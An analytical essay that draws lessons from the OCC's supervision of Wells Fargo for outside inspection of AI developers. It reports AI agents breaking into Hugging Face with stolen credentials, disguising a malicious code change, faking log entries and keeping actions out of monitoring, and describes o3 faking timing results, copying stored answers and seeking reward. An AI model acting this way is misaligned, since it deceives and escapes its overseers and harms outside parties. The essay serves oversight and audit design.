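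An inspector could have noticed the attack from a small sample of runs. About 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched used the message board, which is more than one in a hundred, so about 300 random runs would very probably have included one. But detection wasn't the main obstacle, because a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and on-call staff traced it to agents that were using the internal service as a message board. They advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the test, and apparently nobody then asked why the agents were doing this.

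No independent party has tested OpenAI's account of the cause. The outside investigators' agreement covered seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and how they reasoned. It left out whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, and how well the safeguards worked. Yet The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had publicly argued that investigations of serious incidents should establish how training produced the agents' motives. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. The investigation's formal period began on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts they reviewed were from 7 July or later.

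They also had not seen OpenAI's report before it came out. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a LessWrong post, criticizes the report for including almost no direct quotations of the models' or employees' reasoning, which means outside readers can't check much of it. The finding about motive is therefore better supported than the finding about cause.

OpenAI first offered the investigators two days on site, but they eventually got six. For the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion, so the set was bound to contain many intrusions. On the third visit, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts, which it had found with a simple search for agents that used the message board. The investigators then drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to trace each to a transcript. They concluded that the agents in their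 set accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. This was strong transaction testing because the check did not rely on OpenAI's assurance that the set was complete.

The reading of the transcripts is weaker. AI agents did most of it, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. One AI reader missed a large amount of data, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. The readers also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. For example, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description. The first AI reader did not make clear that this was deceptive, and a second suggested that the first might have been too harsh, since the other agents on the board had approved the change. Mother Jones quotes Ryan Greenblatt as saying that the AI readers' work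 was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

The agents had also faked entries in about 7% of the transcripts. These entries were all small experiments that were easy to spot. Wijk and colleagues saw no larger forgery but could not rule one out. The dates, the numbers of agents and the sequence of events are probably sound, because the investigators could compare the transcripts with the message board. The investigators' descriptions of what individual agents were thinking deserve more caution.

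An inspector who has to use an AI reader can at least measure how well it finds faults, for example by mixing 59 transcripts with known faults into those it reviews. If it flags all 59, it probably misses fewer than 5% of faults of that kind, but it may still miss other kinds.

### Steps for an AI inspector

Suppose a developer's monitors blocked twice as many forbidden network requests this quarter as last, and the managers say that this is because they ran twice as many agents. An inspector could test this explanation in four steps:

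1. **State the rival explanations.** The inspector writes down the managers' explanation and at least one that would be worse news, for example that a new model probes its environment more than the old one did. It is best to do this before the meeting, since a fluent answer makes it harder to think of others.
2. **Name the record that would distinguish them.** Here it is the number of blocked requests per run, by model version. If the managers are right, the rate should be flat. The inspector should decide in advance what result would count against them, and leave the question open if they can't supply the record.
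3. **Draw the sample oneself.** The inspector asks for the full list of runs, checks its length against an independent figure such as computing use, and picks runs with random numbers. The logs should come from a system that neither the agents nor the team under inspection can edit. The inspector should also keep a list of the runs chosen.
4. **Interview people without their managers present.** The most useful people are those who handled the records. In OpenAI's case they would include the staff who were on call on 27 June. An inspector could ask what they saw, whom they told, and what they would have needed to know to stop the test. If the developer chooses the interviewees, the inspector's report should mention it.

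The OCC's examiners would object that they did not have the time. Their compliance team was understaffed, and after the financial crisis two large enforcement orders took up many of their people. No inspector can test everything that managers say, but explanations that would close an inquiry most need testing, because nobody will look again once the inspector accepts them. Testing Tolstedt's answer would have taken a request for a few years of figures and calls to perhaps 140 customers.

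Managers may also take a request for records as an accusation, and an inspector depends on their cooperation in much other work. They are less likely to feel accused if the inspector asks for a record every time, even when their explanation is almost certainly true.

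## Reviewing what staff and models are rewarded for

By September 2010, OCC examiners were attributing complaints at Wells Fargo to the incentives for cross-selling. To check this, they had to learn what the bank demanded of its staff and what happened to those who fell short. The examiners looked at pay several times over the next four years, but the OCC's reviewers found no evidence of in-depth testing before 2015.

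### How one target produces many separate violations

A shared target can produce thousands of similar violations without anyone coordinating them. Bankers with an unreachable quota must either miss it or cheat, and some people in most branches will cheat, though not all in the same way. According to Paul, Weiss's summary of the OCC's 2020 charges, Wells Fargo staff not only opened fake accounts but also delayed accounts that customers had requested until the next sales period, and falsely told customers that some products came only in packages. An inspector who sorts cases by type of misconduct would put these in different categories, although all of them helped staff meet sales goals.

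Firing staff who cheat does little good if their replacements face the same quota. The quota may even drive out honest staff. Suppose one new banker in ten is willing to cheat. Each year 35% of the honest bankers leave because they can't meet the quota, but only 10% of the cheats leave. If the bank replaces everyone who goes, the share of cheats gradually rises from 10% to 28%, even though no one becomes more willing to cheat.

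Wells Fargo treated its roughly 5,300 dismissals for sales violations as problems with individual employees, according to Paul, Weiss' *Lessons Learned from the Wells Fargo Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), a law firm's summary of the bank directors' investigation. Yet the bank's own investigators had reported in 2004 that allegations of gaming were geographically consistent across the company, which is what a company-wide cause would produce. The later finding that simulated funding was most common in California and Arizona fits this explanation if the sales goals caused some cheating everywhere and more where local managers pushed harder.

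### What the OCC reviewed

The OCC's plan for fiscal 2011 included a 66-day review of pay below executive level, which examiners could have done through a company-wide survey or a sample chosen by risk. OCC managers then approved a delay and replaced the review with a 20-day examination of how the bank's internal auditors covered pay. The resulting letter drew no conclusions about pay. The change mattered because an anonymous survey would have reached the staff who were under pressure, and they had a lot to report.

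In a 2012 examination of pay, examiners relied mainly on interviews with the bank's management, the internal auditors' conclusions and earlier work by the Federal Reserve. The plan for fiscal 2013 again called for sampling and testing, and examiners again did neither. The bank gave them a PowerPoint presentation on the branch incentive scheme, and they did what the OCC calls a "high level" review. The January 2014 letter, which found no fault with the scheme, was based only on that presentation and review.

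The OCC came closer in September 2014, when it issued an MRA because too few employees had received poor ratings or lost incentive pay, given the number and severity of the bank's problems. The letter didn't name those problems, but a report to the bank's chief executive that February had listed the monitoring of sales violations in the Community Bank among them. The OCC therefore had a document linking managers' pay to the fake accounts, but it asked the bank to handle pay better in general and did not mention sales.

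The OCC's reviewers acknowledged that examiners had little guidance on incentives for sales staff. That helps explain why the examiners' reviews were shallow. It is a weaker excuse for dropping the tests, since the examiners had twice planned to run them.

### Why the cap on bonuses was the wrong reassurance

The cap Carrie Tolstedt described in 2010, 10% to 20% of cash pay, limited how much bankers could gain by cheating but not how much they could lose by missing the goals.

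The directors' investigators found evidence that sales pressure and goals, more than incentive pay, were the main motive for misconduct. The OCC alleged in 2020 that managers checked on employees daily or even hourly, threatened to fire those who missed their goals, and carried out the threat. It put staff turnover at about 35% a year, significantly higher than at similar banks. It also alleged that the bank's lawyers had protected the bank's ability to fire people for missing goals.

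A hypothetical banker who earns $36,000 a year, at most 20% of it ($7,200) from a bonus, would lose $9,000 if dismissed and out of work for three months. An examiner who looked only at the bonus would miss the larger incentive, which is to avoid dismissal.

The directors had an interest in blaming the division's leaders, and the OCC had its own failure to make up for. But they agree that employees were under pressure. John Stumpf, the former chief executive, agreed in testimony to the OCC that employees had complained about unreasonable goals for years by calling EthicsLine, sending emails, holding protests and going to newspapers.

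Examiners also learned nothing from the cap about the people who set the goals. The OCC alleged that the executives it charged received much of their pay in shares, so they gained when the fake accounts lifted the share price. An executive might gain much more from millions of fake accounts than the few thousand dollars a branch banker might gain from one.

### How to review incentives

An inspector can review incentives in five steps, most of which the OCC could have carried out with records the bank already had.

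1. List every target and what missing it costs. The pay plan covers the bonuses. The other costs, such as low rankings, humiliating calls and dismissal, show up in managers' messages, personnel files and interviews with people who have recently left.
2. Compare each target with what honest work can achieve. Wells Fargo's leaders expected half of the regions to miss their "50/50 plans", so the inspector wouldn't have needed a calculation.
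3. Ask how easily staff could fake the measure, and who checks. The risk managers in the Community Bank answered mainly to the head of the business they were supposed to check. The OCC alleged that when the bank did monitor sales, it referred only the worst 0.01% or 0.05% of offenders for investigation, which came to between 3 and 18 employees a month.
4. Compare violations by unit with pressure by unit. If the target is the cause, the units with the hardest targets should have the most violations.
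5. Check whether managers lose pay when their staff cheat. Wells Fargo took back or withheld more than $180 million from executives, but only after the scandal had become public.

Take an invented branch with five bankers and a quota of 100 new products a week. About 1,200 customers come in each week, one in ten sits down with a banker, and a third of those buy an average of 1.5 products. Honest work therefore sells

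1,200 × 0.1 × 1/3 × 1.5 = 60 products.

Even if half of the customers who sat down bought something, the total would be only 90, but the branch reports 98 sales. Either the inspector's estimate is badly wrong or up to 38 sales a week aren't genuine. Phoning ten randomly chosen customers would probably show which, because if 38 of the 98 sales were fake, the chance that all ten had wanted the product would be less than 1%.

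Suppose one of the bankers has a 30% chance of being dismissed if they miss the quota for a year, and a 5% chance of being caught and dismissed if they fake seven or eight sales a week. Cheating makes dismissal one-sixth as likely, with or without a bonus, so cutting the bonus would barely help. Lowering the quota to 60 would remove most of the reason to cheat, and much better checks would make cheating riskier than missing the quota.

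For the fourth step, the inspector could compare this branch with one that has the same quota but twice as many customers, where honest bankers could sell 120 products. If customers leave far more new accounts unused at this branch, the quota is a likely cause. The branches may differ in other ways, so the inspector could also follow one branch over time to see whether unused accounts rise and fall with its quota.

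### What people at an AI developer are rewarded for

Few people at an AI developer have sales quotas, but launch dates or investors may pressure them. The table adapts the review to these pressures.

| Possible source of pressure | What to find out | Records to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Launch date | What happens to a team that misses it | Release plans and messages about past delays |
| Revenue | Whether a safety problem can hold up an important product | Board papers and forecasts given to investors |
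| Equity | Whether those who approve a release gain from an early one | Pay terms of the people who sign off |
| Promotion | Whether raising a test score counts for more than finding a fault | Promotion decisions over two years |
| Power to delay | Who has stopped a release, and what happened to them | Release decisions and later careers |

The best public evidence is about how OpenAI used its computing power. On 20 July 2026 it shut down a service it used for training because agents had compromised its research systems, and it then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In August, tests suggested that its Astra model might have advanced hacking abilities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that computing power for Astra-class models fell by about 59% the following week, while computing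 power for other models rose by about 17%, making up for most of the drop.

OpenAI was therefore willing to hold back an important model, which is evidence against the idea that commercial pressure always wins. But moving the computers to other research reduced the restriction's impact on the company as a whole, so it is weak evidence of how OpenAI would act if a delay stopped most of its work. The people whose model lost the computing power may also have faced setbacks that don't show up in company-wide figures.

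Other evidence is disputed, including OpenAI's reason for dismissing the safety executive who had objected to a product launch. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, called the Hugging Face attack the "predictable result" of OpenAI's culture, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, while Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, has said the company puts safety into practice. An inspector would learn little from either statement and far more from records of the last ten releases, particularly if they showed who had asked for more time and whether they got it.

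The lawsuit could change OpenAI's incentives. If a court counted each of the roughly 80 losses of control as one violation, the penalties California wants would total about $200,000 per defendant, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. The court might count violations differently, and having to give up any profits from the practices could cost OpenAI much more.

OpenAI designed its first assessments around models and safeguards, so none of its embedded assessors is assigned to review staff incentives. The assessors also cannot read the company's internal Slack messages, where an inspector would look for the equivalent of the Wells Fargo branch managers' daily calls. The OCC examined a presentation about the pay plan but missed the calls, and assessors who see only official documents could make the same mistake.

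### When training rewards passing the check

Developers also set targets for their models. In reinforcement learning, the target is the training reward, a score that a grader, usually automated, gives each attempt at a task. A grader checks only part of what the model did, so it may reward software that passes the tests but doesn't work.

METR found this kind of gaming in about 1% to 2% of test cases when it tested OpenAI's o3 model before the model's release in April 2025, according to The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI*. In one test of how fast a program ran, o3 replaced the timing functions with code that reported very short times. In another, it found the stored reference answers and submitted them as its own.

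Gaming also makes it harder to measure what a model can do. METR (2026) found in June that its estimate of the abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. Wells Fargo's cross-selling figure likewise depended on whether it included the fake accounts. An AI team whose promotions depend on a model's score has little reason to look hard for cheating that raises it, so the incentives of staff and models can reinforce each other.

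Wells Fargo employees who moved money into fake accounts were trying to satisfy a check. According to researchers at METR and Redwood, the agents that attacked Hugging Face went further and broke in mainly to work out how to satisfy a check that did not exist. No outsider has yet tested whether training rewards taught the agents to do this.

### An experiment on what models think the grader wants

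A model that does good work and a model that is only trying to score well behave the same way as long as the grader rewards good work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI, presents a way to tell them apart. It defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about what a grader rewards change its behaviour.

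Researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers trained the copies on these preferences instead of stating them in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve the prompt or recognise a test. They then gave both copies a coding task that a model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor, and ran it about 300 times for each measurement.

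The models were versions of o3 saved at different points in a training run that was meant to improve its abilities and included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

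When the late version believed the grader rewarded finishing, it broke the promise about as often as it had before the researchers changed its beliefs. Its good behaviour at 9% therefore depended on believing that honesty would score well.

The researchers also tested harmless preferences, such as which style of quotation mark to use in code. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the models increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences as training went on, but their response to conflicts between other authorities changed little. The researchers also compared gpt-oss-120b, a different OpenAI model, with versions that others had trained to cheat on tests. On average, the original model's behaviour shifted 33 percentage points towards the grader's preferences, and the behaviour of those versions shifted 86 points.

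These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model give more weight to what the grader rewards. They do not establish that the released o3 behaved this way, because the versions tested had no safety training and the strength of the trend varied between tests. Højmark and colleagues also found that some models recognise such experiments and choose the option they expect the examiner to prefer.

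Reading a model's written reasoning would not have been enough to detect reward-seeking. On tests aimed at this behavior, two versions of o3 mentioned the grader in 30% to 32% of cases but acted to please it in 39% to 42%. At least 7 cases in 100 therefore involved pleasing the grader without mentioning it. OpenAI has also reported that by the end of capabilities training, models sometimes reasoned so elaborately about what would score well that researchers couldn't tell whether the models thought they were being tested.

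### Apollo's test of OpenAI's training

Apollo Research is now assessing what OpenAI's training rewards. Its *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer must be able to make confidently before it can safely continue. The first is that training did not reward subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the methods its developer uses to align or control it or its successors. The pilot's version of this claim, quoted by Mowshowitz, is "Training did not incentivize subversion."

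Apollo will publish a separate report on this claim. According to UA.News, Apollo will get training data, saved models, and the results of reinforcement learning runs, with the model's reasoning and rewards where available. An assessor can search these results for attempts in which a model undermined a control and still scored well, and check whether OpenAI then corrected the reward. The assessor can also test earlier and later versions of a model to see whether this tendency grew. Apollo says the pilot builds on its earlier joint work, including the study of reward-seeking.

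The claim is hard to verify because it is negative. Even if Apollo read 30,000 randomly chosen training attempts and found no rewarded subversion, a run of ten million attempts could still contain nearly 1,000 cases.

Training can also teach a model to deceive without rewarding open subversion. Apollo Research argues that if a model only pretends to be honest during training, each reward meant for honesty strengthens its habit of working out how to game its overseers. An assessor who searched only for blatant sabotage would miss this. UA.News reports that OpenAI found that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for later versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. Apollo should be able to ask what score those attempts received.

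In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI was treating the whole assessment as covering one part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. Chen said assessors had access to OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, along with transcripts, monitors and contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither side has publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026).

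A single run can be informative, since Højmark and colleagues found their trend by comparing versions from one run. But a model may have picked up a habit earlier, in training that Apollo hasn't seen, so a clean result would support a claim only about that run, not about OpenAI's training as a whole. Researchers at Nightingale expect that Apollo will probably have to report an inconclusive result. Such a report would be frustrating, but more useful than the OCC's letter of January 2014, in which examiners found nothing wrong with a pay scheme they had hardly tested.

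### How far a trained model resembles a salesperson

The comparison between bankers and models is strongest when it comes to targets. Both can score well without doing what the target was meant to encourage, and both may learn what gets checked. Punishing individual violations without changing the target won't fix much in either case.

Bankers and models differ mainly in where their motives come from. Bankers wanted to keep their jobs and pay the rent before the bank set any quota, whereas training shapes whatever tendencies a model has. A model can also earn high rewards without any idea of a reward, because training has strengthened behaviour that happens to score well. An inspector therefore shouldn't assume that a model that games a test is greedy or afraid.

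Wells Fargo ended its sales goals in October 2016, which left its staff with much less reason to invent accounts. But when an AI developer fixes a faulty reward, a model already trained on it may keep the behavior it learned, so the developer has to retrain the model and test it again.

Violations by a model are also less independent than violations by staff. Thousands of bankers decided separately whether to cheat, but AI agents may be copies of the same model, so one bad habit can appear in all of them at once. Five hundred similar incidents may therefore be evidence of only one fault in training.

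Much of what the OCC knew about the sales goals came from honest bankers who objected to them. Someone inspecting an AI developer can't count on models to object, but can rerun a model under different conditions, as Højmark and colleagues did, and look up the score it received for each attempt. Bank examiners had no way to test whether a Los Angeles banker who forged a signature would still have done so if convinced that the bank cared only about customers' consent.

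## Changing the inspection plan and seeing corrections through

By January 2014, OCC examiners knew that Wells Fargo had fired staff for cheating to meet sales goals, but they did not change their inspection plan for the year. Nearly four years earlier, the OCC had told the bank to fix the way it handled complaints, but it had since closed that finding with part of the work unfinished. The misconduct continued despite the examiners' knowledge of the firings and the OCC's instruction on complaints.

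### Why the examiners kept to their plan

Under what the OCC calls supervision by risk, examiners rate the risks in each part of a bank and spend most of their time where the risk is highest. Inspectors need some rule like this because no team can check everything. Examiners told Treasury OIG that banks don't fail because of deposit products, and that they rarely looked at sales practices because they considered them low risk. That ranking was sensible soon after a financial crisis.

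The examiners also had to carry out a number of examinations required by law every year. Two large orders took up many of them, one on money-laundering controls at Wachovia, a bank Wells Fargo had bought in 2008, and the other on mortgage servicing and foreclosures. The head of the resident team cancelled examinations to staff this work. American Banker put the whole team at more than 60 people in 2017, but the team's compliance group was short of staff.

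Examiners finished the inspection plan 6 to 18 months before they did the work. Changing it was slow because any change needed a justification, supporting evidence, enough notice and the approval of senior OCC managers.

The auditors replied that the OCC's own handbook, which called for some testing even in low-risk areas, had also provided since 2010 for updating plans throughout the year as risks changed. The examiners conceded that they could have reviewed sales practices in 2014, but said other priorities prevented it. They began the review in February 2015, about 13 months after managers confirmed the dismissals.

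The examiners changed their plans fairly often, but mostly to remove work. They cut down the pay review planned for 2011, and a deputy comptroller approved the cancellation of a follow-up examination on complaints. When Los Angeles sued the bank in May 2015, the examiners immediately added a company-wide review. Dropping an examination was probably easier because it freed staff, while adding one meant taking people from a colleague's project.

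The low risk rating was also partly circular. Examiners kept the plan because they did not think the problem was severe, but they had never measured its severity. In February 2014 a committee of the bank's own risk managers rated sales conduct as a high-impact risk that was increasing. The OCC accepted that assessment and still left the examination until the 2015 cycle.

The OCC has since told its planners to reconsider cancelled or postponed work in the next cycle, and specialists outside the team now review each plan. The auditors did not test these changes. Under the first change, planners would have had to reconsider the pay review, but the next cycle may be a year away.

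### How quickly a plan for inspecting AI goes out of date

A year's delay matters more at an AI developer than at a bank, because models change faster than bank accounts do. METR measures this change with a time horizon, the length of task a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives time horizons of 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The time horizon therefore grew 18-fold in 14 months, doubling about every three and a half months. METR's range for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, so the doubling time could be about two to five months. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* cites METR's older estimate of a seven-month doubling time, which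 covers six years.

Four months is a reasonable doubling time to plan with. If task length doubles every *d* months, tasks are 2^(*t*/*d*) times as long by the time a plan is *t* months old.

| Task length doubles every | Plan 6 months old | Plan 18 months old |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2 doublings (4 times as long) | 6 doublings (64 times) |
| 4 months | 1.5 doublings (2.8 times) | 4.5 doublings (23 times) |
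| 7 months | 0.9 doublings (1.8 times) | 2.6 doublings (6 times) |

An inspector following an 18-month-old plan in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, would have been working from priorities set in January 2025, a month after o1 came out. That plan would probably have set aside little time for agents that work for days and leave each other messages.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin disputes the time horizon as a measure, arguing that METR's tasks are unrealistic and that its human comparison group was small and biased. Also, a model that can do tasks 23 times as long isn't 23 times as dangerous. But the argument for faster planning depends only on the ranking of risks changing within the life of a plan, and it would still hold at the slower rate of doubling every seven months.

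The four-month figure could also be too slow. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated in November 2026 that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

Inspectors could therefore plan tests of models and monitoring one quarter at a time. If task length doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of about 1.7 in a quarter. Pay, reporting lines and the board's work change more slowly, so a yearly plan should be enough for them.

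### The complaint finding, 2010 to 2017

In its finding on complaint management, the OCC asked Wells Fargo for a company-wide system. Treasury OIG and the OCC's own reviewers have described the finding's history.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| March 2010 | The OCC issues the MRA, based on an examination in July 2009, with a deadline of April 2011. |
| February 2011 | Examiners look at the complaint process as part of another examination, because the OCC has cancelled the separate follow-up. |
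| By January 2013 | The OCC has extended the deadline three times, finally to January 2014. |
| February 2013 | The OCC issues a broader MRA on how the bank manages regulatory risk, which includes oversight of complaints. |
| July 2013 | Consultants from McKinsey report that the bank needs a centralised process for analysing consumer complaints. |
| October 2013 | The OCC closes the 2010 MRA and tracks the remaining work under the broader one, with completion due in January 2016. |
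| June 2015 | The OCC issues another MRA on complaints, one of its five on sales practices. |
| September 2016 | Complaint management becomes an article in the order to which the bank consents. |
| April 2017 | The OCC's reviewers report that the bank has still not corrected the problem. |

The MRA was flawed from the start. It did not name a root cause or anyone responsible, and the OCC did not address it to the board. When examiners checked on it in early 2011, they recorded that the bank had identified the people involved, set up two committees, drafted a policy and studied whether a computer system was feasible. These were all preparatory steps, and the examiners did not test any complaints.

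Together, the extensions added 33 months to a 13-month deadline, though they looked more reasonable one at a time. The head of the OCC team approved the last one because the bank had made substantial progress and its project had grown beyond what the OCC had asked for.

The OCC's reviewers wrote that the team closed the MRA without it "being fully corrected". The inspector general's auditors gave a milder account, saying that the bank had met the most significant requirements as originally written. Expectations for analysing complaints had risen since 2010, so the OCC moved the remaining work to the broader finding.

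Both accounts can be true, but the milder one has a weak point. The OCC treated the requirement to manage complaints from all sources as met, even though the bank's new process left out whistleblower referrals. The OCC could reply that it considers such referrals distinct from customer complaints. On either account, the OCC replaced a specific demand due in January 2014 with one part of a large programme due two years later. In November 2013 it sent another letter that drew on the consultants' work but did not specifically mention the weakness they had found in complaints.

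This failure probably prolonged the misconduct less than its length suggests. Customers who did not know about an account could not complain about it, and the examiners were already receiving the EthicsLine reports. The case is better evidence of how follow-up on a finding can lapse than of why the fake accounts continued for so long.

The OCC also sent findings to the wrong people. Its own policy required it to send MRAs to the board or a board committee. Instead, it addressed the April 2015 MRA on sales oversight to Tolstedt, whose division the MRA criticised, and the five MRAs of June 2015 to Stumpf, the chief executive and board chair. The other directors then had to rely on Stumpf to pass the findings on. Sending them to every director might not have been enough, because the board had received reports of sales violations since 2005.

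Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 with many supervisory findings still open. The Federal Reserve, which supervised it, concluded in a review published that April that its supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not done enough to make the bank fix them quickly. Unlike the OCC at Wells Fargo, which lost sight of a specific problem by merging it into a broader finding, the Fed's supervisors had the problems on record. A list of open findings is therefore of limited use unless overdue findings lead to action.

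### Rules for an AI inspector

An inspector can settle most of this when issuing a finding. The table compares the OCC's 2010 MRA with a possible finding on the flaw that METR and Redwood Research found in OpenAI's monitoring in the summer of 2026. Everything in the right-hand column except the flaw itself is illustrative.

| | OCC's complaint MRA | Possible finding on OpenAI's monitoring |
|---|---|---|
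| Fault | No company-wide system for managing complaints | Agents could keep hundreds of actions out of the monitoring |
| Root cause | Not named | Why the monitor could not see those actions |
| Owner | Not named | The executive in charge of monitoring |
| Deadline | 13 months, extended three times | 30 days, with one extension at most |
| Evidence for closing it | Mainly policies and procedures | Evaluators try the exploit again, with variations, and it fails |
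| Recipient | Not the board | The board's safety committee |
| If overdue | A later deadline | Evaluators publish that the finding exists and how old it is |

The evidence for closing is the most important row. OpenAI's patches were still unverified when The Straits Times reported on them in October. The evaluators could check them by repeating the attack. If the exploit had worked in one attempt in four before the patch, and the patch had changed nothing, 11 straight attempts would all fail only about 4% of the time. The evaluators should also try related exploits, since a patch may block only one route.

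If standards rise while a finding is open, the inspector should issue a new finding for the extra work and keep the old one open until the developer has met it as written. The OCC could have done this in 2013.

A strict deadline may encourage a cosmetic fix. Wells Fargo got its last extension partly because it was building something more ambitious than the OCC had required, and refusing the extension might have led to a worse system. An inspector could allow extra time on condition that the developer takes a temporary precaution, such as not running agents where it can't monitor them.

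Developers will object to publication because a description of an unfixed flaw could help attackers. The inspector can publish the finding's severity and age and withhold the details until the developer has fixed the flaw.

Publishing a list of lessons lets others ask whether a regulator has acted on them, as senators did with the OCC. In January 2018, nine months after the agency published its nine lessons from Wells Fargo, seven senators claimed, perhaps wrongly, that it had acted on none of them. Cocheo's *OCC fires back at Senate critics* reports that the agency answered eight days later with a table of actions and completion dates, and said that it had dealt with eight lessons and would finish the ninth by June.

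Inspectors also need unassigned time. An embedded team the size of Apollo's, with six people for four months, has 24 person-months and could hold five in reserve. If nothing urgent came up, the team could use the reserve to test areas it had rated safe, chosen at random so that the developer couldn't predict them. If an inspector had ten such areas and tested two each quarter without repeats, covering them all would take 15 months.

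Keeping staff time in reserve for emergencies leaves less for planned work, and evaluators are scarce. Business Standard reports that METR has struggled to hire enough researchers. But emergencies also take time from a team that keeps no reserve, and the OCC's examiners cancelled examinations to handle theirs.

### Whether current agreements require any follow-up

The published terms of the current agreements do not appear to require a developer to correct what evaluators find. The terms Mowshowitz quotes from OpenAI's November agreements cover access, redactions and publication. They set no deadline for fixing a fault and give the assessors no right to come back and check.

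Two planned studies could provide some of this follow-up. METR's second assessment at OpenAI will test the company's monitors and may show whether the flaws from the summer remain. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that Transluce plans to study in 2027 how OpenAI uses test results to decide whether a model is ready for release. That study would show whether bad results affect release decisions.

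Anthropic has given METR, whose staff have employee-like access there, stronger rights to publish. According to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report on NDTV, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. METR could therefore tell the public about a fault that Anthropic had not fixed, but the reported terms do not oblige Anthropic to fix it.

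Anthropic also expects embedded evaluators to "verify that it is keeping its safety commitments", according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. If those commitments included promised corrections, the evaluators would have something close to a duty to follow up on them. When it announced the partnership, Anthropic said the details were "still being worked out".

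For now, evaluators mostly follow up voluntarily. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it promised an updated review if later changes to the report materially affected its opinion. In May, METR (2026) found that the section on AI research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on too small a staff survey. In November, METR published its own study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR could follow up its criticism this way because it had the access and staff, which a smaller evaluator may lack.

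The agreements could add a follow-up duty with little change. OpenAI already lets Apollo say publicly when the company declines to confirm something Apollo learned from an employee. The same clause could let Apollo say publicly when OpenAI has not shown by an agreed date that a fix worked.

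## Limiting growth when management is no longer trusted

A firm can tolerate bad publicity about an overdue finding for a long time. By early 2018 Wells Fargo was under orders from the OCC and the CFPB, and its parent company had not fully corrected the risk management problems that the Federal Reserve had found. On 2 February the Fed imposed a growth cap, which bars a firm from growing on a stated measure until it meets stated conditions. No regulator has imposed one on an AI developer, but OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their own work in 2026, and those pauses help show what an outside cap would add.

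### What the Fed ordered

The Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist* (2018) capped Wells Fargo's total assets at their level on 31 December 2017, about $1.95 trillion. A bank's assets are mostly loans, securities and cash, and deposits fund most of them, so a bank that can't add assets can't take in much more money.

Starting at the end of June 2018, the Fed checked the cap once a quarter using the quarterly average assets the company already reported. It took the mean of the current quarter's average and the previous quarter's, so if the company averaged $1.90 trillion in one quarter, it could average $2.00 trillion in the next. Using averages also made the cap harder to game, since selling assets on the last day of the quarter and buying them back the next morning would barely change the figure.

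The bank could still do every kind of business. The Federal Reserve's *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018) mentions accepting deposits and making consumer loans as examples. To get the cap lifted, the company had to complete four steps:

1. Within 60 days, submit one plan for better oversight by the board and another for managing compliance and operational risk across the firm.
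2. Get the Fed's written acceptance of both plans.
3. Carry them out, and have outside experts whom the Fed found acceptable review the results by 30 September 2018.
4. Get written notice from the Fed that it had met all the conditions.

Once the improvements were part of normal business, outside experts were to review a second time whether they worked and would last. The cap could end before this review, but the rest of the order could not.

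The Fed made every director sign the order and required the board to report progress each quarter. Four directors were to leave within the year. The OCC had sent its 2015 findings to the managers it was criticising, but the Fed made the board answer for the repairs.

### Why use such a blunt limit?

Janet Yellen, who then chaired the Fed, said the bank would not expand "until it is able to do so safely". The cap was also easy to check. Inspectors could see whether the bank's assets had grown by reading one line of a report, whereas judging whether a huge bank manages its risks properly requires testing many controls in many businesses. The cap could hold the bank at its existing size while that slower work went on.

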